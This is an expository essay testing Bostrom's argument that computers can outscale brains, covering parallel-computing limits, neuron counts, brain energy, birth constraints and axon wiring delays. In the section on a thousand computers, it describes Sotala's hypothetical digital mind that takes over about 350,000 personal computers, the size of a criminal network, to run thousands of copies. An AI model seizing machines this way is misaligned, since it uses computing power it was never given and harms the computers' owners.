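# Scaling computer hardware beyond the brain: networked computing, neuron counts and physical limits

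## The claim that computers can keep growing and brains cannot

Brains and computers both process information with very large numbers of small parts that pass signals to one another. The most important parts of a brain are neurons, or nerve cells, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. A computer uses transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but computers don't have that constraint. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded that machines can therefore keep growing where brains have to stop, and that this is one reason to expect machines that far outthink people.

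The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this claim in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. He writes that the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. Skull volume and metabolism are the most obvious limits on the number of neurons in an animal, but cooling, development time and signal delays over distance may also matter in larger brains. Computer hardware, by contrast, is "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". A supercomputer can fill a warehouse or more, and high-speed cables can connect it to additional machines elsewhere.

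The number of computing elements is the third of five hardware advantages on Bostrom's list. The first two are the speed of the elements and the speed of communication between them, where he works out how large a brain could be if signals had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. The last two are storage capacity and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. Five software advantages follow, among them the ease of copying a program. In an endnote, Bostrom calls the whole list disjunctive, meaning that his argument succeeds if even one item gives machines a large enough lead. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a later page on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly says that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. Refuting the claim about numbers therefore would not refute the wider argument, and the wider argument is not evidence for the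 claim about numbers.

Some of that evidence is in the endnotes. For the "very high physical limits", Bostrom thinks it very likely that information processors can use molecular-scale parts and grow to at least the size of a planet, and he places the ultimate limits far beyond even such a "Jupiter brain". He cites a 1999 essay by Anders Sandberg on how physics limits a huge computer's density, processing speed and communication times, and a 2000 paper by the physicist Seth Lloyd on the most powerful computer that physical law permits. Bostrom notes that Lloyd's machine is not meant to be technologically plausible. These sources are good support for "very high" but much weaker support for "indefinitely scalable", which is a claim about engineering. For the warehouses, he cites, among other works, an estimate that data centres used 1.1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity. That figure is evidence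 that a great deal of hardware existed, but it doesn't show how much of it any one program could use.

### Terms from neuroscience and computing

A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, the fibre that carries its own signal to other cells. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* explains that the signal passes from the end of the axon to the next neuron across a small junction called a synapse. It usually crosses chemically. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, so the connections far outnumber the cells. The count of 86 billion comes from researchers who dissolved brains, separated out the cell nuclei and counted those that took up a stain specific to neurons. They counted 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons for adult men.

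A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, and an accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI. The usual example is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which can do many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is more specialised and is designed for operations on large tables of numbers. A GPU needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress. Operators mount servers in racks, and a data centre houses thousands of such chips and the network that joins them. In *The Datacenter as a Computer*, Barroso (2009) argued that the large new data centres were more than collections of servers in one building, because much of their hardware and software had to work together.

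A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, such as addition or multiplication. The term also refers to a total number of these operations, while FLOP/s is the number per second. When Bostrom wrote, the fastest computer in the world was China's Tianhe-2, at about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The largest computations used to produce AI models probably passed a total of 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Tianhe-2 would take about 94 years to perform 10^26 operations.

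Those computations are training runs. An AI model contains a large set of learned numbers, called parameters, and training is the long computation that sets them by exposing the model to examples. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Training and inference make different demands on hardware because a training run is a single job in which the chips depend on one another's results, while answering a million users is closer to a million small jobs.

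The links between machines differ in latency and bandwidth. Latency is the time even a very short message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A lorry full of hard disks has very high bandwidth because it can deliver a library's worth of data in hours, but its latency is too high for a conversation because every message, however short, also takes hours to arrive.

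### Earlier versions of the argument

Bostrom had made many parts of this argument in the 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) was mostly about dates and extrapolated from Moore's law, which he took to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months. But he also saw that a builder could do without the fastest processors by connecting many moderately fast ones, either in one box or over a local network. He mentioned a plan to draw 10 trillion operations per second from the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, when the fastest supercomputer could perform 1.5 trillion.

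Bostrom was more guarded about these methods than the 2014 passage suggests. He wrote that borrowed home computers work best on tasks that are very easy to divide, such as trying every possible key to break a code. He expected better connections to help, and thought brain simulations should divide fairly easily too. Extra chips also cost money. The US government had ordered a machine of 3 trillion operations per second for $94 million, and he concluded from the price that even massive extra funding would bring only a very modest gain in the short term. His emphasis had changed by a postscript of 2000. IBM was planning Blue Gene, a computer that would get its power from massive parallelism (many processors working at once), and Bostrom now thought it important to read Moore's law as a statement about how much computing a given sum of money buys.

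The essay also explains why exponential growth has to end. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that spreads outward for a time t can reach at most a sphere of radius ct, whose volume grows as the cube of t. Physics also limits the information that a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. In the long run, total computing power can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time. This limit rises eightfold between year 100 and year 200 of the expansion, whereas doubling every eighteen months over the same century would multiply computing power by about 10^20. Short of new physics, then, "indefinitely scalable" can only mean that computers have no nearby limit like the one the skull places on the brain, not that they can grow forever at the pace of recent decades.

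Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, covered the same subject two years before Bostrom's book. He uses "digital mind" to mean any mind that runs on a computer, whether a new design or a copy of a human brain. He sorts the possible advantages of such minds into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve themselves, easier co-operation (which includes copying minds), and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He counts any hardware beyond the minimum needed to match a human brain as an advantage.

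Sotala then separates two kinds of extra power, a distinction Bostrom's passage on numbers does not make. Serial power is the speed at which a machine takes successive steps, and more of it lets a mind think faster. A lead of only 10% gives the equivalent of more than an extra month every year. Parallel power is the number of steps a machine takes at once. Sotala observed that recent gains in computing had increasingly been parallel, so a bigger machine might not think any faster. It might instead follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision, rather like a person with a larger working memory. This seems to be the most careful account in the early literature of what more elements would be good for, though Sotala offers it only as a possibility.

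### What the claim assumes

Spelled out, the argument from numbers needs five things to be true.

1. Brains have a ceiling on their number of neurons.
2. People can add computer hardware in modules, again and again.
3. Cables make the added modules part of one system.
4. The limits that physics sets lie far above present machines.
5. More computing elements make for more intelligence.

Bostrom supports these claims very unevenly. A ceiling on brain size is easy to accept for present-day humans, although the sperm whale shows that biology can produce larger brains than ours. Any data centre shows that hardware is modular, but each module needs electricity and costs money, as his own $94 million example illustrates. He supports the claim that the physical limits are far off with the endnote on planet-sized computers.

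The two assumptions that matter most for intelligence have the weakest support. The passage establishes that remote machines can exchange data with a supercomputer over cables. Whether they then behave as one system depends on how often the task requires an exchange, which Bostrom does not discuss.

Bostrom begins his case for more computing elements by observing that minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate us from other apes and had major consequences, so he doesn't credit size alone. Sotala adds that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. Some whales and dolphins are a counterexample, which Bostrom himself raised in his 1998 essay. They have a much larger cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) than humans but lack human-level abstract understanding or language. He granted that a large cortex is apparently not sufficient,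 and suggested that some simple difference might explain the gap, perhaps an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships. That reply is reasonable, but it means that size does little good unless something else is also right. The comparison also mixes units, because the passage counts neurons in brains but cites warehouse-sized computers, whose transistors are not equivalent to neurons.

### A thousand computers, one task or many

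Suppose a thousand identical computers each have their own job that takes an hour. After an hour they have finished a thousand jobs. They need no cables between them, and if one breaks down, the other 999 carry on.

If a job would take one computer a thousand hours and the work divides perfectly, a thousand computers can finish it in one hour. But if 1% of the work has to run in strict sequence, that part takes ten hours however many machines there are, and the rest, split a thousand ways, takes about one hour more. The thousand computers are then only 91 times as fast as one, and a million would be just under 100 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites: if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). The formula overstates the speedup because it allows no time for messages between the machines.

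Sotala takes a well-known answer to Amdahl from the computer scientist John Gustafson. People usually give a bigger machine a bigger problem, and in practice the extra work is work that can be divided among processors. In the example, the thousand computers could spend a thousand hours on a job whose divisible part was a thousand times larger, and the ten hours of sequential work would be a small fraction of the total. Extra hardware may therefore produce a larger or more detailed result even when it cannot produce a faster one.

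Neither arrangement determines how clever the result is. If each of the thousand computers runs a copy of the same poor translation program, they translate a thousand books at a time, all badly. If they are used together to train one new program, it may translate better, but that depends on the method and the data as well as on the hardware.

The argument involves three quantities. Installed capacity is all powered computing hardware, whatever it is used for. Single-job capacity is how much hardware one job can use before waiting for data or repairs wastes much of it. Capability is how much the resulting system can do. Bostrom draws a conclusion about capability, but the warehouses and cables he cites are direct evidence about installed capacity.

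Supercomputing specialists have long made a similar distinction. In the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), "capacity computing" means running many smaller problems at low cost, and "capability computing" means using a machine's full power on one problem. "Capability" here is close to single-job capacity and has nothing to do with intelligence. The report's best example is SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence and outperformed any single supercomputer at that task. The same computers would have done very poorly on a weather simulation, because neighbouring parts of the atmosphere affect each other and the computers would have had to swap partial results constantly over slow links. Single-job capacity therefore depends on the task as well as the machine, and no single number describes it. The National Research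 Council's *Future Directions for NSF Advanced Computing Infrastructure* (2014) added that the distinction is arguably somewhat artificial, since a large machine can serve in either role. That is true of a machine designed for tightly linked work, but not of the volunteers' home computers.

The difference also affects what a growing digital mind would look like. In an endnote on collective intelligence, Bostrom distinguishes one mind spread over many processors, which might simply be a fast mind, from a group of many minds. Sotala's calculation describes a group. He supposes that a digital mind needs 10^13 FLOP/s and that it takes over about 350,000 personal computers, as many as the largest criminal networks of his day, each a hundred times as powerful as a computer of 2012. Together they would provide roughly 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to run 12,000 copies of the mind. The copies might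 pool their earnings and, if they co-operated well, control a good deal of wealth. But each would be exactly as clever as the first, because the calculation divides the hardware among separate minds.

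## What energy, birth and body size allow a brain

Bostrom's two most obvious limits on a brain are skull volume and metabolism. The number of neurons and the energy each one uses determine how tightly these limits constrain it. Researchers have had good measurements of both quantities only since about 2009, and from very few brains.

### Counting neurons

Neurons are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, which makes sampling difficult. The older method, stereology, counts cells in small volumes of thinly sliced tissue and scales up the count, so it works best where the tissue is uniform. For half a century the usual figure was 100 billion neurons, according to *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). The mathematician Alain Goriely could find no clear study behind that number and suggests in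 *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that it simply emerged in the literature.

The isotropic fractionator, the dissolving method behind the figure of 86 billion, avoids the problem of uneven tissue by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. A researcher grinds each main part of the brain in detergent, which leaves the nuclei whole, and shakes the liquid to spread them evenly. The researcher then adds a fluorescent dye, counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scales the count up to the full volume to get the total number of cells. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), for example, the team counted four samples from each suspension, with between 60 and 300 nuclei in each. To pick out the neurons, the researcher then stains the nuclei with an antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of nearly all neurons. A few types of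 neuron lack it, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. Goriely worked out from the published averages and ranges that the individual counts were about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. He found just one other study of whole human brains, which used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, which ends where the men's interval begins.

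It isn't clear why the two studies differ. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and adjusting for weight would raise the women's average neuron count to about 79 billion. But weight predicted neuron count poorly among the women, since the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Age or small differences in laboratory procedure might also explain the difference. Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's neurons, defended the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025), but recommended using it cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld also replied to Goriely. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he conceded that people vary a lot but thought approximate figures were still worth having.

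*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* applied stereology to four Danish brains and concluded that the soup method gives reliable totals, at least outside the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain. Counts for the cerebral cortex alone are less settled. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

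A range of roughly 60 to 100 billion neurons would therefore reflect the uncertainty better than the single figure of 86 billion. This uncertainty matters little for a question about limits, because it is less than a factor of two and the machines Bostrom has in mind would exceed the brain by far more than that.

### The energy cost of a neuron

Biologists used to assume that larger brains have larger neurons that each use more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this in six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. She multiplied published measurements of glucose use per gram of brain in awake, resting animals by the weight of the brain, then divided by the number of neurons.

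From mouse to human, the number of neurons rose 1,213-fold and total glucose use rose 1,264-fold. Glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold, with no clear relation to brain size or neuron density. In any of these animals, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) a day. A human brain therefore uses about 516 kcal a day, which is equivalent to 129 grams of glucose or 25 watts.

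At the same energy use per neuron, a brain with ten times as many neurons would need about 5,200 kcal a day, or 250 watts. The human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which implies a total of some 2,600 kcal a day. If the rest of the body stayed the same, a person with the larger brain would have to eat about 7,200 kcal a day, nearly three times as much as now. An electric kettle draws around ten times as much power as the larger brain would, but supplying 250 watts to a brain is difficult for an animal, which has to find, chew and digest its food and then pump the energy to its head.

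The estimate is based on only six species, and the human entry uses the neuron count from the four men. If that count is too high, each neuron uses more energy than Herculano-Houzel calculated, although the total for the brain stays the same because it comes from glucose use and weight. The average also doesn't show how much energy use per neuron differs between regions. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, but a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. A billion cortical neurons use about 15.5 kcal a day, so multiplying only the cortex by ten, from 16 billion neurons to 160 billion, would add about 2,200 kcal a day.

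Herculano-Houzel thinks that neurons work close to the limit of a fixed energy budget. She points out that visual stimulation raises energy production in an awake person's visual cortex by only 8 to 12%, while anaesthesia cuts the brain's glucose or oxygen use by about 45% as the person loses consciousness. These figures suggest that the budget is tight, but they don't show that physics fixes it. Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, review one very active type of neuron that seems to have become more energy-efficient in humans than in rodents. Its membrane leaks fewer ions, so the cell spends less energy pumping them back, and fatty insulation covers more of its axons. They mostly infer these savings from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour, so it is hard to say how large the savings are.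 Still, the findings suggest that evolution can change how much energy a neuron needs.

### Feeding time, body size and cooking

Gorillas can weigh three times as much as people but have only about 33 billion neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, put this down to the length of the day. Their model balances the energy that a primate can eat against the energy that its body and brain need:

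hours of feeding × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons in billions, and each side is in kcal a day. The left side is based on 11 species of non-human primate, all eating raw food. Energy intake rises with body mass to the power of 0.526, but the body's energy needs rise faster, to the power of 0.75. Up to a point, a bigger body therefore helps to fuel a bigger brain, but beyond that point extra body mass leaves less energy for neurons.

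A primate that feeds for 8 hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, in a body of 24 kg. With 10 hours, about the most that gorillas manage, the maximum is 113 billion, in a body of 64 kg. Under this formula, a 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons takes in about 237 kcal an hour and needs about 2,210 kcal a day, which would take more than 9 hours of feeding. With ten times as many neurons, the same person would need to feed for 29 hours a day.

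Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that our ancestors must have escaped the limit, probably by cooking, which makes food quicker to chew and easier to digest. They place the change at *Homo erectus*, an early human species with an estimated 62 billion neurons, which would have had to spend more than 8 hours a day eating on a raw diet. They support the model by noting that it roughly reproduces the feeding times of living apes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they did not measure how much the animals ate per hour. They estimated it by dividing each species' expected energy needs by its observed feeding time, so the model was bound to match those times to some extent.

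In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016) also objected to the model's foraging assumption, because it is based on primates that eat fruit and leaves, whereas our ancestors also ate seeds and meat. They let the yield of an hour's foraging vary independently of body mass. They also raised the body's energy needs by almost half to allow for an active life, which by itself makes a large brain harder to feed. Even so, at 500 kcal an hour, foraging for raw food for 5 to 6 hours a day would support a human body and brain. As evidence for such a yield, they cited the Hadza of Tanzania and the Kalahari Bushmen, who forage for 3 to 5 hours a day and bring in 2,140 to 3,000 kcal.

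Cornélio and colleagues had two further arguments against cooking. They found strong evidence of controlled fire only from about 790,000 years ago, when *Homo erectus* had existed for a million years and brains had been growing steadily for even longer. They also fed mice nothing but raw or cooked beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, and the mice on cooked meat ate more. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that cooking did increase the energy mice got from meat and tubers.

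The reanalysis makes a good case that cooking was not strictly necessary. It doesn't show that early humans obtained 500 kcal an hour from raw food, since the Hadza and the Bushmen are modern people with fire and good tools. Old campfires also leave poor traces, and four days of beef is a narrow test of a theory that also covers roots and tubers. National Geographic made the more modest point that the 2012 paper left open whether meat and fat could have supplied enough energy without cooking.

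Cornélio and colleagues call a trade-off between body and brain unlikely, but their own equation contains one. The loss of body mass may be small, since they estimate that a 110 kg gorilla could lose 10 kg and support about 60 billion neurons on the same food. The title of *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* also reports a trade-off between body mass and cortical neurons in large carnivores, so primates may not be a special case.

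Both sides agree that energy intake limits a wild animal's brain, and their models give similar results for very large brains. A forager with ten times our neurons who gathered 500 kcal an hour would still have to forage for about 15 hours a day. Foraging time doesn't limit people who buy their food.

### Birth

A human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, while the average for other primates is 43%. The traditional explanation, the "obstetrical dilemma", is that walking upright favours a compact pelvis while a large-headed baby needs a wide one, so babies have to be born early. The main rival explanation is that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than its mother's metabolism can keep supplying, at around 2.1 times the energy she uses at rest when not pregnant.

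That ceiling of 2.1 came from a single study of 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. In four of the studies, the women's average passed 2.1 before birth, and across all 12 the mothers' energy needs kept rising with no sign of a plateau. Cordey and colleagues also calculated that a baby at 40 weeks would have to weigh 4.9 kg, far above the usual birth weight, for its own needs to reach the supposed ceiling. Most of the last measurements date from around week 36, so the studies could have missed a plateau in the final month. Still, the results are strong evidence against one fixed ceiling that sets the date of birth. A 2026 review, *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, still lists the mother's metabolism among the likely constraints.

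The pelvic explanation is also disputed. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* cites experiments in which women walked and ran as efficiently as men despite their wider pelvises, and notes that other primates also have a tight fit at birth. In *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) reply that comparing the averages of the two sexes mixes the effect of hip width with those of other differences between them. Among individual women, they found that wider hips were associated with slightly higher energy use. They also think walking is not the only limit on pelvic width, because a wide birth canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders such as prolapse.

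A much larger study of volunteers in the UK Biobank, a health database, fits this broader version. According to the summary in *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* (2026), people with wider birth canals walked more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip, while women with narrower ones had fewer pelvic floor disorders but more obstructed labours. The pelvis therefore seems the better supported of the two limits on newborns, though Haeusler and Webb co-wrote both the paper that defends it and the one that criticizes the rival theory.

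Neither limit restricts adult brain size much. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* modelled birth in australopithecines, upright-walking relatives of ours from 2 to 4 million years ago. It suggests that they already could not deliver babies whose brains were as large, relative to adult brains, as those of newborn apes. Adult australopithecine brains were around 500 cubic centimetres, and ours are about 1,300. If the simulations are right, adult brains more than doubled in size after the pelvis had begun to limit brain size at birth, by growing more after birth.

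That growth also needs energy, which the mother supplies for a long time. According to the maternal energy hypothesis, the energy she can provide early in her offspring's life, through pregnancy and milk, limits brain size. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* considers this well supported for large-brained apes and humans, but notes that neither this hypothesis nor its competitors hold across all groups of mammals. The maternal energy hypothesis is also looser than the claim of a fixed ceiling, and the results from the 303 women do not refute it.

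### Childhood

The human brain takes years after birth to finish developing. Humans have the longest juvenile dependency of any primate, and *First Bites*, a review of infant feeding, attributes our slow growth at least partly to the size of our brains. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution*, count this long immaturity among the constraints on brain size because other people have to feed and protect the child. They also see an advantage in a long childhood, which gives children more time to explore and be taught.

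The body tends to grow more slowly when the brain is developing fastest, which is some evidence that the two compete for energy during these years. But this is only a correlation, and we can't tell from it how much longer childhood would last with twice the neurons. There is no obvious point at which a longer childhood becomes impossible, as there is for fitting a larger head through the pelvis. A longer childhood is harder to sustain, and whether a species can sustain it depends on how much help parents get.

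### Heat

Nearly all of the energy a brain uses becomes heat, and the blood carries most of it away. A human brain receives roughly three quarters of a litre of blood a minute, and 25 watts warms that much blood by about half a degree Celsius. A brain of the same shape with ten times the volume and energy use would have only 4.6 times the surface, so it would produce about twice as much heat per square centimetre of surface. But if blood flow also grew tenfold, the blood would still warm by about half a degree. The whole body would then have to shed about 350 watts instead of 125, day and night, which is comparable to walking briskly without stopping. This would be uncomfortable, particularly in a hot climate, but physically possible.

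Blood flow has to grow anyway, because the brain stores very little glucose or oxygen. Luppi and colleagues argue that the parts of the cortex that expanded most in humans have already outgrown their oxygen supply and get some of their energy by breaking down glucose without oxygen. If they are right, blood supply may be a tighter limit than cooling, although their proposal rests on several indirect lines of evidence.

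Body temperature might also affect the maximum number of neurons. Lingam (2022), in *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, added it to the feeding-time model. For a 70 kg primate that feeds for 8 hours a day, the maximum rises from 34 billion neurons at 37 °C to 85 billion at 38.3 °C. This result assumes that warmth speeds up feeding much more than it raises the body's energy use, and the feeding figure comes from warm-blooded land animals in general, not from primates. Lingam presents the model as a rough exploration. It covers only the energy budget, not whether a warmer body could keep a large brain cool.

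### Which of these limits could people remove?

Physics requires a brain to have a source of energy and a way to lose heat, but a primate's pelvis, a 10-hour limit on feeding and the use of 6 kcal per billion neurons are results of evolutionary history. So is the way a brain packs its cells. According to Herculano-Houzel, a human brain has about ten times as many neurons as a rodent brain of the same size would have, because neurons get larger in bigger rodent brains but not in bigger primate brains.

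Farming and shops have already removed the limit that foraging set on food energy, and caesarean sections allow the birth of babies whose heads are too large for the mother's pelvis. A child's skull grows along with the brain, so it limits brain size less than it seems to. A surgeon could in principle make more room in an adult's skull, but this would not add new neurons or connect them to the old ones.

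Changing the genes that control growth is more promising in principle. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* reports that breeding animals for brain size also changed how many neurons they had. Some genes found only in humans, including *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, help enlarge the fetal cortex and can stimulate the production of neurons. An edited embryo would still need a mother who could nourish it, a sufficient blood supply and many years to grow up, and the extra neurons might not form useful circuits. Changing growth genes could also do harm, since mutations in some others cause abnormally small brains and cognitive deficits.

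Brain tissue grown in a laboratory does not have to fit inside a skull or be carried by a mother. Researchers already grow brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue that imitate early development, but these are typically only a few millimetres across. It would take nearly 40,000 spheres 4 millimetres wide to equal the volume of one human brain. The main obstacle is again supply, because without blood vessels, oxygen soaks in only a short way from the surface, and cells in the middle of a larger clump die. If researchers solved this problem, they could in theory keep adding tissue, which would use the usual 25 watts for every 86 billion neurons. But signals would take longer to cross a larger brain.

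## How distance and wiring limit a large brain

Brain tissue in a laboratory could grow beyond the limits set by the skull, pelvis and digestive system, but its neurons would still have to send signals to one another along axons. Axons take up space and carry signals more slowly than cables do. A larger brain needs longer axons and more of them, and there is no easy way to make them all faster.

### How fast axons conduct

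An axon's conduction speed depends on its thickness and on whether it is insulated by myelin, a fatty coating. *The brain timewise* (Hari and Parkkonen, 2015) reports that speed rises in proportion to diameter in insulated fibres, but only with the square root of diameter in bare ones. A fibre that is four times as thick therefore conducts four times as fast if it is insulated but only twice as fast if it is bare, and in both cases it takes up 16 times as much space per centimetre of length.

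Bostrom gives 120 metres per second (m/s) as the top speed of nerve signals. Some nerve fibres reach it, but those that connect parts of the cortex are much slower. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) measured such fibres in three human brains and one macaque brain with an electron microscope, in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. The human fibres were between 0.16 and 9 micrometres thick (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), and in nearly all samples the average was below 1 micrometre. From earlier experiments, they report speeds of about 50 m/s for a 10-micrometre fibre in a cat's peripheral nerves, up to 27 m/s in the cortex of monkeys, and less than 1 m/s in bare fibres. They could measure only insulated fibres, because the bare ones had disintegrated, so their data probably miss some of the slowest connections.

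Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025), in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, analysed nearly 400,000 insulated fibres from five donors. From the thickness of the fibres and their insulation, they estimated a median speed of 3.4 m/s in the corpus callosum, the main bundle between the two hemispheres, and 2.7 m/s in short fibres just beneath the cortex. At 3.4 m/s, a signal takes 44 milliseconds (ms) to travel 15 cm, roughly the length of the longest fibres within the cortex. The donors were 60 to 78 years old, and age probably affects insulation. But Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, found a similar pattern in living people. They electrically stimulated the brains of 17 patients who had electrodes in place for clinical monitoring, and found that most connections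 were slow and a few were very fast.

Those few fast fibres seem to keep large brains responsive. Hari and Parkkonen estimate that delays between the human hemispheres range from 3 to 300 ms. The shortest delay is below 5 ms in all mammals, whatever their brain size, because a small share of the fibres gets thicker as brains get larger. Most fibres are about as thick in large brains as in small ones. Liewald and colleagues hypothesise that this slow majority may be useful, because a neuron that receives signals after a range of delays could detect patterns that unfold over time, such as those that distinguish the sounds b and p.

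### Why thickening every fibre does not help

Thick fibres carry signals quickly, so a large brain could in principle make all of its fibres thick, but this would push its neurons further apart. Wen and Chklovskii (2005) compared these two effects in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*.

Suppose that each of N neurons sends one long insulated fibre of diameter D across a brain of width L. Ignoring constants such as π, the fibres take up a volume of N × L × D². If they fill most of the brain, whose volume is about L³, then:

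L³ = N × L × D², so L = D × √N

The speed of an insulated fibre is B × D, where B is about 5 m/s per micrometre. The time to cross the brain is therefore:

L / (B × D) = √N / B

The delay depends only on the number of neurons, not on the diameter of the fibres, because doubling the thickness of every fibre doubles both the signal's speed and the distance it travels. For the roughly 10 billion neurons that Wen and Chklovskii assume for the human cortex, the delay is about 20 ms, while for the 10 million in a mouse's cortex it is about 0.6 ms. With ten times as many neurons as the human cortex, it would be about 63 ms. These estimates are only good to within a factor of ten or so, but the way the delay grows with the number of neurons is more reliable.

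The same formula shows why it makes sense to thicken only a few fibres. Making 1% of them ten times as thick would widen the brain by about 41%. Signals in the thick fibres would arrive in about a seventh of the time, while all others would take 41% longer. Hari and Parkkonen note that chip designers make a similar compromise, using many thin wires for short distances and a few thick, fast ones for long distances.

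Bare fibres, which make up most of the wiring within a small patch of cortex, are harder to speed up. Once they fill most of the space, making them four times as thick doubles the speed but quadruples the distances, so signals take twice as long. Very thin fibres are no better, because they carry signals more slowly and the distances stop shrinking, since the synapses still take up room. The best thickness is about the width of a synapse, close to what anatomists observe.

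Wen and Chklovskii think this explains why brains have separate grey and white matter. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, most of the synapses and the short local wiring, while white matter consists mainly of long insulated fibres. Running many long fibres through the grey matter would push neighbouring neurons apart and delay the signals between them, and thickening the bare local fibres could not make up for the delay. Keeping most of the long fibres in separate tissue avoids this problem. The argument assumes that evolution favoured short average delays, so it is a plausible account of how the brain's layout arose, not proof.

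### Connections that a larger brain has to give up

The discussion so far has assumed that each neuron has only one long fibre. Connecting every neuron to every other would take far more wiring. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, calculates that U units need U(U − 1) links if each has a direct link to every other and the two directions count separately. Ten units need 90 links and a hundred need 9,900. In a fully connected human brain, every neuron would need 86 billion connections instead of the thousands it has.

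Wen and Chklovskii also estimated the delays in a network whose n neurons all run close enough to one another to form synapses. The space for those potential synapses grows as n², so the network's width, and with it the delay, grows as n^(2/3). A network of about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a small column of cortex, can keep delays within about a millisecond. For the whole human cortex, the delay would be several seconds. Brains therefore connect neighbours densely and distant regions sparsely.

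Even sparse connections take up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. Hofman reports that white matter makes up 6% of the volume of the neocortex (the large, layered part of the cortex, together with the fibres beneath it) in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. Across mammals, the volume of white matter grows roughly as the volume of grey matter to the power of 4/3, so a brain with twice as much grey matter has about 2.5 times as much white matter.

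That rule does not show the differences between groups of animals. In rodents, according to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, a tenfold increase in cortical neurons goes with about a hundredfold increase in white matter, and the average axon's cross-sectional area roughly doubles, making it about 1.4 times as thick. In primates, average axon thickness barely changes. A primate brain can therefore add neurons with a much smaller increase in wiring than a rodent brain can, at least over the range of sizes that exists today.

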